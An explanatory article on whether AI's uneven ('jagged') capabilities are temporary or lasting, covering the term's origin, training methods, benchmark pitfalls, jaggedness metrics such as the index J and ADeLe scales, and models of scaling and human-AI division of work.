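# Whether the uneven ("jagged") capabilities of AI are a passing phase or a lasting feature

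## What uneven AI capability is, and the two views on its future

Artificial intelligence systems improve faster at some tasks than at others. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can outdo most experts at one task and then fail at another that most adults find easy. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, meaning that the tasks a system does well and badly do not follow the order of difficulty that people expect. A gap is a task or ability at which a system does much worse than people, even though it matches or beats them at tasks they find harder. Researchers disagree about whether the gaps will mostly go away as the systems improve, or whether jaggedness will last because machine minds come about so differently from human ones.

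On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a particular function equals zero, which bears on how often prime numbers occur. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after several separately written checkers had accepted it.

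Eleven days before the proof, Ethan Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) described a test of Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2. Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. Fable read Auden's published scholarship, covered the 35 major works on the list and had other AI agents check the facts. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version, a fifteen-week course website with tests, was "accurate and joyless". When told to make something beautiful, Fable produced a childish game about ringing bells. When asked why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, it wrote confident readings that ignored what Auden had said about the poem. Fable caught none of these faults itself, though each took only minutes to fix once Mollick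 pointed it out.

Comparing the proof with the poetry course is a little unfair. The proof took months of repeated work under an expert's guidance, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report that Torres summarizes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), whereas Mollick typed a few sentences. Mollick's own test offers a better comparison because all its prompts were short. Fable worked out how to control a small light-up keyboard that, as far as Mollick could tell, has no public instructions, and wrote six playable games for it on the first try. It also wrote a business plan that would have impressed Mollick if a team of MBA students had produced it. Yet the same model could not tell that its course was dull. Mollick is not sure what to make of this, and says the cause might be a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted.

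Mollick concludes that jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" (fluent but false statements), and that this makes it harder to describe. He calls the result "Jagged AGI". Here he defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. He had used the same phrase in April 2025, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, about models so unreliable that people often needed expertise to work out where to trust them.

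### Where the term comes from

The word "jagged" goes back to an experiment reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated as a working paper in September 2023. Mollick helped to run the experiment, in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic assignments with no AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks that involved inventing and marketing a product, the consultants with AI finished 12.2% more of the work, did it about 25% faster, and produced better results.

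The opposite happened on one further task, a brand-strategy case in which the consultants had to reconcile a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed the important clues in the interviews, and many consultants followed its answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues illustrated the lesson with a diagram. A smooth line joins tasks that seem equally hard to a person, and the frontier of what AI can usefully do zigzags across it, so two tasks side by side on the line may fall on opposite sides of the frontier.

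In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied the word to AI models in *Jagged Intelligence*. (Mollick replied to point out the earlier paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it, according to the exchange that O'Toole reproduces in *Phrase* (2026).) Karpathy gave examples of leading models wrongly saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and that "barrier" has two r's. The models could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlapped. In people, he wrote, knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. An employer can therefore infer from a candidate's physics degree that the candidate can also count letters, but the same inference fails for a language model.

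### How companies train and test the models

Much of the dispute depends on how the models acquire their abilities. The first and broadest stage is pretraining. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay that shares Karpathy's title, explains the procedure. The model receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the missing word more probable. The process repeats over web pages, books, transcripts and any other text the company can obtain. Nobody selects individual skills at this stage, and the model may learn anything that helps it predict the next word.

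Shorter stages follow, in which people write or rank answers so that the model learns to hold a conversation and follow instructions. *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) describes another major stage that the leading companies added in 2025, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks (formally called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards). The model attempts a problem, usually by writing out a long chain of reasoning, and a program checks the answer. Attempts that pass earn a reward, and training makes the steps that led to them more likely. The model learns tactics such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations because they earn rewards, without anyone having to show it how to reason.

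"Checkable" here means that fixed rules can label an answer right or wrong, according to Raschka in *The State Of LLMs 2025*. This is why mathematics and computer code are the typical material, although the method can extend to other fields. Because such a reward is hard to cheat, companies can run this training for far longer than the stages that depend on human ratings. In 2025, it took up much of the computing power they had intended for pretraining.

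Researchers test models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items, each meant to measure one ability. GSM8K, for example, contains more than eight thousand elementary-school arithmetic word problems. But benchmark scores can mislead. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones, which The Yale Review essay argues is a strong sign that the older problems were in its training data. Karpathy adds that benchmark items are almost always checkable, so a company can build practice tasks close to the test and train on those. This raises the score, but it is hard to say how far the ability extends beyond the test.

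*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to measure jaggedness. It uses the term "capability profile" for a system's scores across a stated list of tasks or abilities. Even a profile with two entries can be jagged. In an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner said that the best models of a year earlier answered about half the questions correctly on a benchmark of PhD-level problems, but struggled to say whether two lines in a drawing crossed once or twice.

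### The transient view and the lasting view

The transient view is that jaggedness will largely disappear as AI systems improve. Toner, who works at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, does not share this view. She considers its purest expression to be a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chart shows the computing power behind successive models rising over time. Aschenbrenner labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high-school student, and the line continues to an automated AI researcher. Ranking models on such a scale assumes that their abilities rise together, as a child's do.

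The reason for this expectation is that once AI systems can do AI research, they can work on whatever they are still bad at. The Riemann proof gave this argument fresh support. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could be catastrophic, said that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", including making better AI. Mowshowitz quotes the remark in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The condition about testing matters a good deal, though, because no program can certify some qualities, such as whether a poetry course is a pleasure to take.

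Karpathy began close to the transient view. In 2024 he thought the failures on his list were "not fundamental issues", though he expected that fixing them would take more than larger models. By the end of 2025 he was writing that training a language model is more like "summoning ghosts" than raising an animal, because nearly everything about the process differs from what shaped the human brain, and that jagged performance is therefore unsurprising. He still thought further fine-tuning might change the ghosts over time, according to a post quoted by the blogger lnebres in *speaking with ghosts*.

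The case for lasting jaggedness is that machine minds are made differently from human ones. The Yale Review essay comes closest to making this case without qualification. It attributes language models' strange failures to their learning by predicting text, whereas people explore, intervene in the world and care how things turn out. It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind call jaggedness a structural property of current architectures and ways of scaling them up, which leaves open whether later designs will share it.

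Toner's own version of the lasting view is more about timing. She expects AI to keep getting better but stay bad at some important things, in part because success is much easier to verify in some kinds of work than in others. She says this is compatible with AI surpassing people at most or all things in the long run, and with severe disruption well before then. She compares it to an example from chemical engineering, a fluid between a hot plate and a cold one. The temperature will even out eventually, but if the flow is turbulent, hot and cold swirls persist long after mixing has begun. Someone who thinks only about the end state will miss most of what happens. Expecting lasting jaggedness doesn't mean expecting weak AI, since a system that can break into computer networks is dangerous even if it can't plan a wedding.

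### Three questions inside the dispute

"Will jaggedness go away?" can mean at least three things, and people on both sides slide between them.

One question is whether the particular gaps known today will close. The record so far favors the transient view. For years, the standard joke about language models was that they could not count letters. That gap has closed, though it outlasted some remarkable successes. The interviewer in Sana Labs' *Ethan Mollick* remarked that models could already win gold at the mathematical Olympiad by the time OpenAI could say, a couple of weeks before the conversation, that ChatGPT could find the three r's in "strawberry". Toner does not deny any of this, and says that performance is probably improving on many of the weaknesses she lists.

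Whether the whole profile will flatten relative to people is a separate question, because a profile can become more uneven even as every known gap in it closes. Suppose one model does mathematics as well as a good graduate student but reads diagrams worse than a child, while its successor reads diagrams as well as an average adult and does mathematics better than anyone alive. The successor has closed the old gap in reading diagrams, but the distance between its best and worst abilities, each measured against what people can do, may well be larger. A flat profile also does not imply a capable system. By the definition that Morris and colleagues use, a model that fell below people by the same margin at every task would be perfectly smooth.

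Another question is whether a patient search will always find new tasks that people can do and the system cannot. Mollick's test is slight evidence that it will, since he still found failures of taste after most of the simple errors had gone, but this is only one tester's experience with one model. The claim also needs to be more precise before anyone can test it, because a failed search may only mean that nobody searched hard enough. It matters how much effort a search takes, and whether it finds a mistake that ordinary users would meet within a week or a contrived puzzle that nobody would meet by accident.

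A person can consistently believe that known gaps will close, that AI's abilities will not even out, and that new gaps will appear. Toner's position is close to this. Aschenbrenner's chart places AI on a single ladder from preschooler to researcher, which makes little sense unless its abilities become even or nearly even. When Karpathy wrote in 2024 that the failures were not fundamental, he meant known gaps. Many of those gaps have since disappeared, which supports his claim but doesn't show whether the ladder is the right picture.

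## How unevenness is measured, and why it depends on comparison with people

Finding out whether AI's abilities are evening out requires comparing scores on very different tests. Percentages are no use for this because they depend on how hard each test is. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88% on a mathematics contest and 41% on a set of visual puzzles, but a harder contest and easier puzzles would have reversed the order without any change in the model. Morris and colleagues propose comparing each score with human performance instead, and summarizing the results in one number, the jaggedness index J.

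### The jaggedness index

The calculation starts from a list of tasks. For each task the evaluator picks a human baseline, either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts, and finds its average score μ and standard deviation σ, which describes how widely people's scores spread around the average. The model's score x then becomes a z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 1 means that the model scored one standard deviation above the average person. If people's scores follow a bell curve, that puts the model ahead of about 84% of people, while a z-score of −1 puts it ahead of about 16%.

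Models outdo people at some tasks by so much that a single enormous z-score would swamp all the others. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the scores at a limit C. Any z-score above C becomes C, and any below −C becomes −C. They use C = 3 as an example and admit that such a ceiling is somewhat arbitrary, though an evaluator could tie it to a percentile. (On a bell curve the top 1% of people begin at a z-score of 2.3 and the top 0.1% at 3.1.) J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

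J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the clipped score on task i, and z̄ is the mean of the clipped scores. J is 0 when the model has the same z-score on every task, and it can't exceed C.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tests. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a 15-question contest for high-school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles made of colored grids. The solver sees a few "before" and "after" pairs, works out the rule that connects them, and applies it to a new grid. On the 2025 AIME, human entrants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score was (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, and Gemini scored 41%, for a z-score of −1.02. The mean of the two z-scores is 0.49, and each lies about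 1.50 away from it, so J = 1.50.

Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 14.25 on the AIME and 75% on the puzzles. Those results convert to 2.29 and 0.47, which gives J = 0.91. Morris and colleagues interpret the fall of about 0.6 in the index as Gemini becoming smoother in this simplified case. They offer the numbers only to illustrate the method.

Two tasks are too few to establish a trend. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores, so the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 means only that Gemini's puzzle-solving caught up somewhat with its mathematics.

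The tests also have ceilings. A perfect score on the AIME corresponds to a z-score of 2.50, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could improve by only half a standard deviation in mathematics, but by more than two and a half on the puzzles. Almost any successor that did better on both would therefore have had a lower J. A model with perfect scores on both tests would get J = 0.47, no matter how uneven it was on harder ones.

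Adding a third task could make J rise instead of fall. If both models were two standard deviations below people at following a long conversation among several speakers, for example, J would rise slightly, from 1.70 to 1.76, because Gemini 3 Pro's other abilities would be further above its weakest one.

### How the choices change the result

Morris and colleagues describe three kinds of list an evaluator could use: cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding and writing, and the jobs that people actually give to AI systems. Psychologists usually divide cognition into ten to twenty broad abilities, which is a convenient number for a profile, but a list drawn up for people may leave out abilities that only machines have. Catalogs of practical skills are far longer. The European Commission's catalog has about 14,000 entries, so evaluators have to choose among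 them, perhaps somewhat arbitrarily. A list of the jobs that people give to AI will change with the economy and lag behind what the systems can do. It will probably also make the systems' abilities look more even than they are, since people tend to stop giving AI the tasks it gets wrong.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts human psychological tests to score AI systems in ten domains, with a well-educated adult as the standard. It gives GPT-4 an overall score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%, and reports that their profiles were highly jagged. The models did well on tasks that depended on knowledge, but one of the main findings was a critical deficit in storing long-term memories. Neither of the tests in the Gemini example could have revealed that deficit, because a model that retains nothing from one day to the next can still win a mathematics contest.

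The human baseline matters as much as the task list. The AIME is open only to students who have reached a qualifying score in an earlier contest (Mathematical Association of America, *2025-26 AIME Thresholds Are Now Available*). The puzzle baseline comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which recruited more than 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to try the harder half of the puzzles. So the example compares Gemini with talented young mathematicians on one test and with ordinary internet workers on the other. Average adults would score close to zero on the AIME. If they were the baseline, both models would reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and J would be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

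The rules of the test also affect the baseline. LeGris and colleagues allowed three attempts at each puzzle. People averaged 47.8% on the first attempt, and with that figure as the baseline, the two values of J would be 1.14 and 0.56.

A more basic problem is that the puzzle z-scores use the wrong standard deviation. LeGris and colleagues calculated a success rate for each of 400 puzzles, and 22.8 is the standard deviation of those rates, so it measures how much the puzzles differ in difficulty. Ranking a model against people requires a standard deviation that measures how much people differ in skill. Morris and colleagues therefore can't infer from a score of −1.02 that Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked with the bottom 16% of people. The standard deviation across people is probably larger than 22.8. About a third of the participants solved every puzzle they tried and a sixth solved none, although luck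 must explain some of this because each person received only five puzzles. A larger standard deviation would move both models' puzzle scores closer to the human average.

Tools also affect measured unevenness. Morris and colleagues compare a model without tools to unaided people, but point out that in practice both have calculators, search engines and code. If running code lifted both Geminis to full marks on the AIME, J would rise to 1.76 and 1.01, because only their strong subject would have improved. Tools can also improve performance in a weak subject. In one system that LeGris and colleagues report, GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 candidate programs to solve the puzzles and reached 42%. That was about twice the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with minimal prompting, though Claude is a different model and took only 150 of the puzzles. If the people in the baseline also had tools, their average would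 change too.

The table compares these variations. The rows for average adults, tools and a third task use the assumed scores just described.

| Version of the calculation | J, Gemini 2.5 Pro | J, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| As Morris and colleagues published it | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| People get one attempt at each puzzle | 1.14 | 0.56 |
| Average adults take the AIME | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Tools bring both models to full marks on the AIME | 1.76 | 1.01 |
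| A third task at which both models score −2 | 1.70 | 1.76 |

Gemini 3 Pro's index, J, ranges from 0.56 to 1.76 even though the model stays the same, so a published value means little without its task list, baseline and test conditions.

### Why people count as smooth

Every version of the calculation uses people as the reference, and Morris and colleagues think this is inherent in the subject. Models, they write, are jagged "only insofar as they differ from typical human capability distributions." The average person's score on any task is μ, which gives a z-score of 0, and a row of zeros has a J of 0. The average person is therefore perfectly smooth by definition, even though people recognize faces easily and are very bad at multiplying eight-digit numbers. If the average AI system were the baseline instead, people would be jagged, with unusually high scores on tasks such as seeing whether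 two circles overlap.

Only the average person has a smooth profile, though, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that no individual is equally good at everything. We can estimate an ordinary individual's J. If people's scores on different tasks were uncorrelated, a randomly chosen person's z-scores over a long list of tasks would have a standard deviation of about 1. In reality, people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If the correlation between any two tasks is r, a person's J will typically be around √(1 − r), or 0.84 for a correlation of 0.3.

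So a J of zero is the wrong target for a humanlike system. On just two unrelated tasks, about one person in five would have a J of at least 0.91, which is Gemini 3 Pro's value. This doesn't show that Gemini's profile is humanlike, because J measures only how far apart the scores are. A model could have the same J as an ordinary person but have strengths and weaknesses where no person has them.

The consultants who trusted GPT-4's wrong answer in the experiment at Boston Consulting Group were judging the task by how hard it seemed to them, so human difficulty is the right reference for predicting that kind of mistake. The stronger claim, that unevenness in AI has no meaning apart from human difficulty, is harder to defend. One way to test it is to see how much unevenness remains on measures that don't use the average human score.

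### Measuring without the human average

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks instead of ranking test-takers. Its method, ADeLe, has 18 scales, each for one demand a question can make, such as logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of natural science, or working out what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with written descriptions and examples for every level. A puzzle that begins "all A are B, some B are C" might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for working out what other people believe. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those that five of the researchers settled on for a sample of the questions.

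To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions on which no other demand has a higher rating, plot the model's success rate at each level, and fit a curve. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the figure for natural science was 4.3. This figure is calculated from the model's results alone. It also changes much less than a percentage score when the mix of questions changes. Llama averaged 62% on the natural-science questions, and adding enough copies of the hardest ones would have lowered that average below 40% without changing the ability figure.

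The resulting profiles were uneven. Among the 15 models tested, all from early 2025 or before, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering were better at logic, at picking out relevant information, and at questions about other people's minds, although only about 300 questions were of this last kind.

The ratings also predicted individual failures. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, a simple program trained on the ratings gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% for kinds of task absent from the program's training data and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. Much of the unevenness in these models therefore followed demands that a person can read and understand. This is evidence against the view that jaggedness is just failures scattered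 at random, although many failures remain unexplained.

Comparing one scale with another again requires a comparison with people. A model that reaches level 4 in logic and level 3 in science is uneven only if the levels mean the same thing on both scales. Zhou and colleagues made the levels comparable by basing them on how many people can answer a question. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and one in 1,000 at level 4. They based these estimates partly on statistics about how many people reach each stage of education. The method doesn't use the average person's score, but its unit of measurement still depends on the human population.

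A profile can look flat or jagged depending on the units used. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) checked whether one step up makes success ten times rarer on every scale. They collected questions from school assessments and reasoning tests with known human success rates, and had language models estimate what share of the world's population would answer each one correctly. Each extra level made success about 32 times rarer on the scale for volume (how long a task takes), 17 times rarer for attention and 5 times rarer for knowledge. For comprehension the factor was close to 1, so questions with higher ratings were hardly any harder for people.

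A model at level 3 for both volume and knowledge has a flat profile on the original scales. If each level instead multiplies rarity by the new factors, about 32 for volume and 5 for knowledge, the model's performance would match one person in about 33,000 on volume and one in about 130 on knowledge. Romero and colleagues also conclude that, once the scales share a unit, the knowledge of current AI stands higher relative to people than its other abilities do. Their factors are rough. When they tested the language models' estimates on international school assessments where the true answer was known, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 percentage points on average. But no plausible error would make the factors for volume and knowledge equal.

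*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* uses temperature to explain the underlying difficulty. The step from 1°C to 2°C is the same amount of warming as the step from 2°C to 3°C, so it makes sense to add and subtract degrees. Nobody knows how to build a scale of AI capability whose steps are equal in this way. Subtracting one z-score from another, as J does, relies on the reasonable convention that a standard deviation of human skill in mathematics is the same size as one in visual reasoning.

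Another approach, the "Rosetta Stone" method, uses only the results of AI models. It puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so it can rank models that never took the same test. The scores mean little by themselves. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose capability score is 2.54, and adds human scores to the scale so that readers can interpret such numbers.

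A worse problem with a scale made only from models is that it can't detect a weakness they all share. Researchers often look for hidden abilities with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which scores rise and fall together across a population. Studies of language models have found one, two or three such abilities. The ADeLe Team, the group behind Zhou's scales, explains that the method misses an ability that nearly every model has, or nearly every model lacks, because it produces no differences in scores. The team also says it is inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that models are jagged.

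That last point goes too far. Suppose ten models all read diagrams much worse than people and do mathematics much better, and the stronger models are stronger at both. A single factor would explain every difference among the ten, but each would still be jagged compared with people. Comparing models only with each other can't reveal a gap they all share. That requires a standard from outside the group, and people are the obvious one.

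The clearest case of unevenness that doesn't depend on comparison with people is inconsistency between nearly identical tasks. Joshua Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how users often see a model give a crisp, correct answer to one prompt and a confident wrong answer to another that looks much like it. Small changes in wording, formatting or length can be enough to cause this. People usually judge which prompts look alike, but that judgment isn't needed if the evaluator changes only something that makes no difference to the answer, such as the names in an arithmetic problem. An evaluator who didn't know how well people do arithmetic could still see that the model had solved one version and failed the other.

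*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects other examples from recent research, including larger models that do worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks and models that become less accurate when they take more reasoning steps. These irregularities also appear when researchers compare a model only with itself or with related models.

J can miss all of this because it is calculated from average scores. One model might solve the easier 75% of a set of puzzles every time, while another might have a 75% chance of solving each puzzle, depending on how it was phrased. Their z-scores would be identical, but only the first model would be easy to work with.

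Jaggedness across different abilities exists only relative to people, because someone has to decide what level of mathematics counts as equal to a given level of diagram-reading. Inconsistency within a single ability doesn't depend on that comparison. The dispute over whether AI's capabilities will become more even is mostly about different abilities, so it needs a human reference.

### An AI that is better than people at everything

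An AI system that surpassed people in every domain could still be very uneven, even though no whole domain would be a gap. For example, its z-scores might be 4 in one domain and 40 in another. If the evaluator clips them at 3, both become 3 and J = 0, the same as for the average person. Without clipping, the mean is 22, each score is 18 away from it, and J = 18, many times higher than for either Gemini model.

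Clipping the scores treats everything beyond the best humans as equal, so it discards the differences that would matter in such a system. Leaving them unclipped allows scores that don't correspond to any human. On a bell curve, a z-score of 4 corresponds to about one person in 30,000, and the best of all eight billion people would score a little above 6, far below a score of 40. With this formula, a believer in the transient view could cite the clipped J as proof that jaggedness had vanished, while a believer in the lasting view could cite the unclipped J as proof that it had increased enormously.

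Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they take seriously the possibility that a sufficiently advanced system would teach itself whatever it was still bad at. That might well remove every weakness relative to people, but the system's capabilities could still be uneven. To be even, they would have to exceed people's by the same margin everywhere, and a system improving itself has no obvious reason to aim for that.

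*On Jaggedness* (2026) argues that if AI is very uneven, then by the time its worst ability reaches the human level, its average and best abilities will be far above it. Anyone who waits for the worst ability to catch up before taking AI seriously may feel cautious but will react late. According to the essay, as of May 2026 the best abilities were still improving while the worst remained well below people's, so the gap between them was growing.

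Even if an AI were better than people at everything, unevenness would also affect how they divide their work, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a person can fix one computer program or edit one article, and an AI can fix 40 programs or edit 4 articles. For each article edited, the AI gives up fixing ten programs, while the person gives up fixing only one.

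Suppose the AI and the person each have ten hours, and a client needs 20 articles edited and as many programs fixed as possible. Working alone, the AI spends five hours on the articles and fixes 200 programs in the other five. If the person edits ten of the articles, the AI finishes the rest in two and a half hours and fixes 300 programs. If the person fixes programs instead, the two together fix only 210. If the AI were perfectly even, four times as fast as the person at both jobs, the person's ten hours would add ten fixed programs whichever job they did.

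The example depends on the AI's time being scarce. The person's ten hours of editing save two and a half hours of the AI's time, so no sensible client would pay the person more than that AI time costs. If AI time cost a dollar an hour, the person could earn at most $2.50 for the ten hours. Comparative advantage shows that people would have useful work to do, but not that it would pay enough to live on.

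*On Jaggedness* has a model of production without this scarcity. A job consists of several steps, whoever is better at a step does it, and the job's output is the product of the scores on each step. Suppose a person scores 1 on both of two steps and an AI scores 0.5 and 8. The AI alone produces 4, but the two together produce 8. Once the AI is better at both steps, the person no longer contributes. Morris and colleagues suggest that very jagged systems are more likely to complement human workers than to replace them. This is most plausible while the AI is still worse than people at some steps, and it also requires a divisible job. *On Jaggedness* points out that when the steps an AI does well are hard to separate from those it does badly, an employer may have to give all of them to either the person or the AI.

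"Better than people" can mean better than the average person, better than the best person in each field, or better than everybody on every problem. These standards differ widely on the grid puzzles. People's average success rate on the 400 harder puzzles was 64.2%, but at least one of the roughly ten people who tried each puzzle solved it in 395 cases. A model that solved 75% of these puzzles would beat the average but fail 100 puzzles, at least 95 of which some person had solved. No individual could meet the strictest standard either, so it would be odd to require it of a machine before calling it superhuman.

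Whether an AI's best, average or worst results matter most depends on the work. In mathematics, one correct proof settles the question, however many attempts failed before it. But when a chatbot talks to millions of people, a single terrible conversation can do someone lasting harm, even if the average conversation is excellent.

An average can also hide a gap inside a domain, so whether an AI is superhuman in every domain depends partly on how finely the domains are divided. Suppose an AI diagnoses 99% of patients correctly and doctors manage 90%, but the AI's errors all involve one condition that doctors never miss. The AI is superhuman if "diagnosis" is a single entry on the task list, but if that condition has its own entry, the AI's z-score there will be about as low as the formula allows. Similarly, people have learned to beat programs for the board game Go that are stronger than any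 human champion.

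## Whether more data and computing power fill the gaps

The simplest argument that jaggedness is a passing phase is based on scaling laws. As developers pretrain models on more text with more computing power, the average error in predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Web text contains examples of many skills, including multiplication, so the argument is that a model that keeps getting better at predicting all of it should eventually improve at whatever it still does badly.

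### From preschooler to AI researcher

*From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening essay of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), applies this argument to whole models in a chart that runs from preschooler to automated AI researcher. The vertical axis shows "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with efficiency gains from better algorithms. Computing power alone grew 3,000- to 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow another 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, and to bring a second jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-school student.

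Aschenbrenner's best evidence is a list of tests on which models did well sooner than experts expected. In 2021 the best models solved about 5% of MATH, a set of problems from high-school contests, and the benchmark's creators doubted that larger models alone would do much better. The best score reached 50% by the middle of 2022 and over 90% by 2024. Since Aschenbrenner counts better algorithms as a kind of scale, these scores don't show how much of the improvement came from size alone.

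Aschenbrenner conceded that GPT-4 was "still somewhat uneven", but blamed most of its limitations on obvious ways in which developers had left it "hobbled". He argued that better tools and step-by-step reasoning would let the model use abilities it already had.

The argument from scale is weakest where it infers improvement in a particular skill from a fall in average error. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, trained two versions of a small model on the same text, but gave one extra information about spelling. That version's average prediction error was only 0.5% lower, yet it counted the letters in words correctly 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the other. Accuracy at a skill can therefore more than double while average error hardly changes, and presumably it can also stay low while average error falls.

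### A model of scattered knowledge

The economist Joshua Gans wrote *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* partly to explain why surprising failures continue while average scores improve. Gans places every task on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number, and along the line these numbers follow a rough random path called Brownian motion. The answers to two tasks a distance d apart differ by a random amount with variance d. Nearby tasks therefore tend to have similar answers, though even a small step can change the answer noticeably.

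The AI knows the correct answers at scattered points. For a task between two known points, its best guess lies on the straight line that joins their answers. If the points are a distance L apart and the task lies at a distance d from one of them, the variance of the true answer around that guess is

u = d(L − d) / L

This uncertainty is zero at the known points and reaches L/4 halfway between them. Its average over the interval is L/6, because d averages L/2 and d² averages L²/3.

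The known points fall at random with an average density of λ per unit of length (a Poisson process), so the average interval has length 1/λ. An evaluator who gives every interval equal weight therefore finds a mean uncertainty of 1/(6λ).

Users will do worse than that, because a long interval contains more tasks than a short one. Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. When the points are random, weighting each interval by its length gives an average of

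E[L²] / E[L] = (2/λ²) / (1/λ) = 2/λ

where E stands for the average over intervals. A sixth of this is 1/(3λ), so the mean uncertainty for a random task is twice the figure that the evaluator found.

In this model, scaling means raising the density λ. Doubling λ halves the mean uncertainty and makes no task less certain. But the relative spread stays the same, because the standard deviation of the interval lengths always equals their mean, 1/λ. The interval a user lands in is still, on average, twice as long as the mean interval, and some tasks are still many times less certain than others.

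Whether this amounts to lasting jaggedness depends on whether users' tolerance for error stays fixed. Suppose an answer is useless when its uncertainty exceeds today's average. Gans's formulas imply that about 39% of tasks are over that limit now. Doubling the density would leave about 12% over it, and a tenfold increase would leave only about one task in 180,000. In the model, scaling therefore nearly eliminates failures for users with fixed needs, which supports the transient view. Failures persist if users keep moving on to tasks with less room for error, as the lasting view holds. Gans does not say how much computing power it would take to double the density.

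The constant relative spread also depends on assumptions that Gans chose for convenience, namely that known points are equally dense everywhere and that scaling adds new ones at random. If some regions had few points and scaling added few more there, those regions would stay weak while the rest improved, and the relative spread could grow. If developers instead aimed new points at the widest intervals, the relative spread would shrink. With perfectly even spacing, the mean uncertainty would be 1/(6λ), half of what random spacing gives at the same density. The assumption that all tasks lie on a single line matters less. With more dimensions the formulas change, but users still land disproportionately in the large empty regions.

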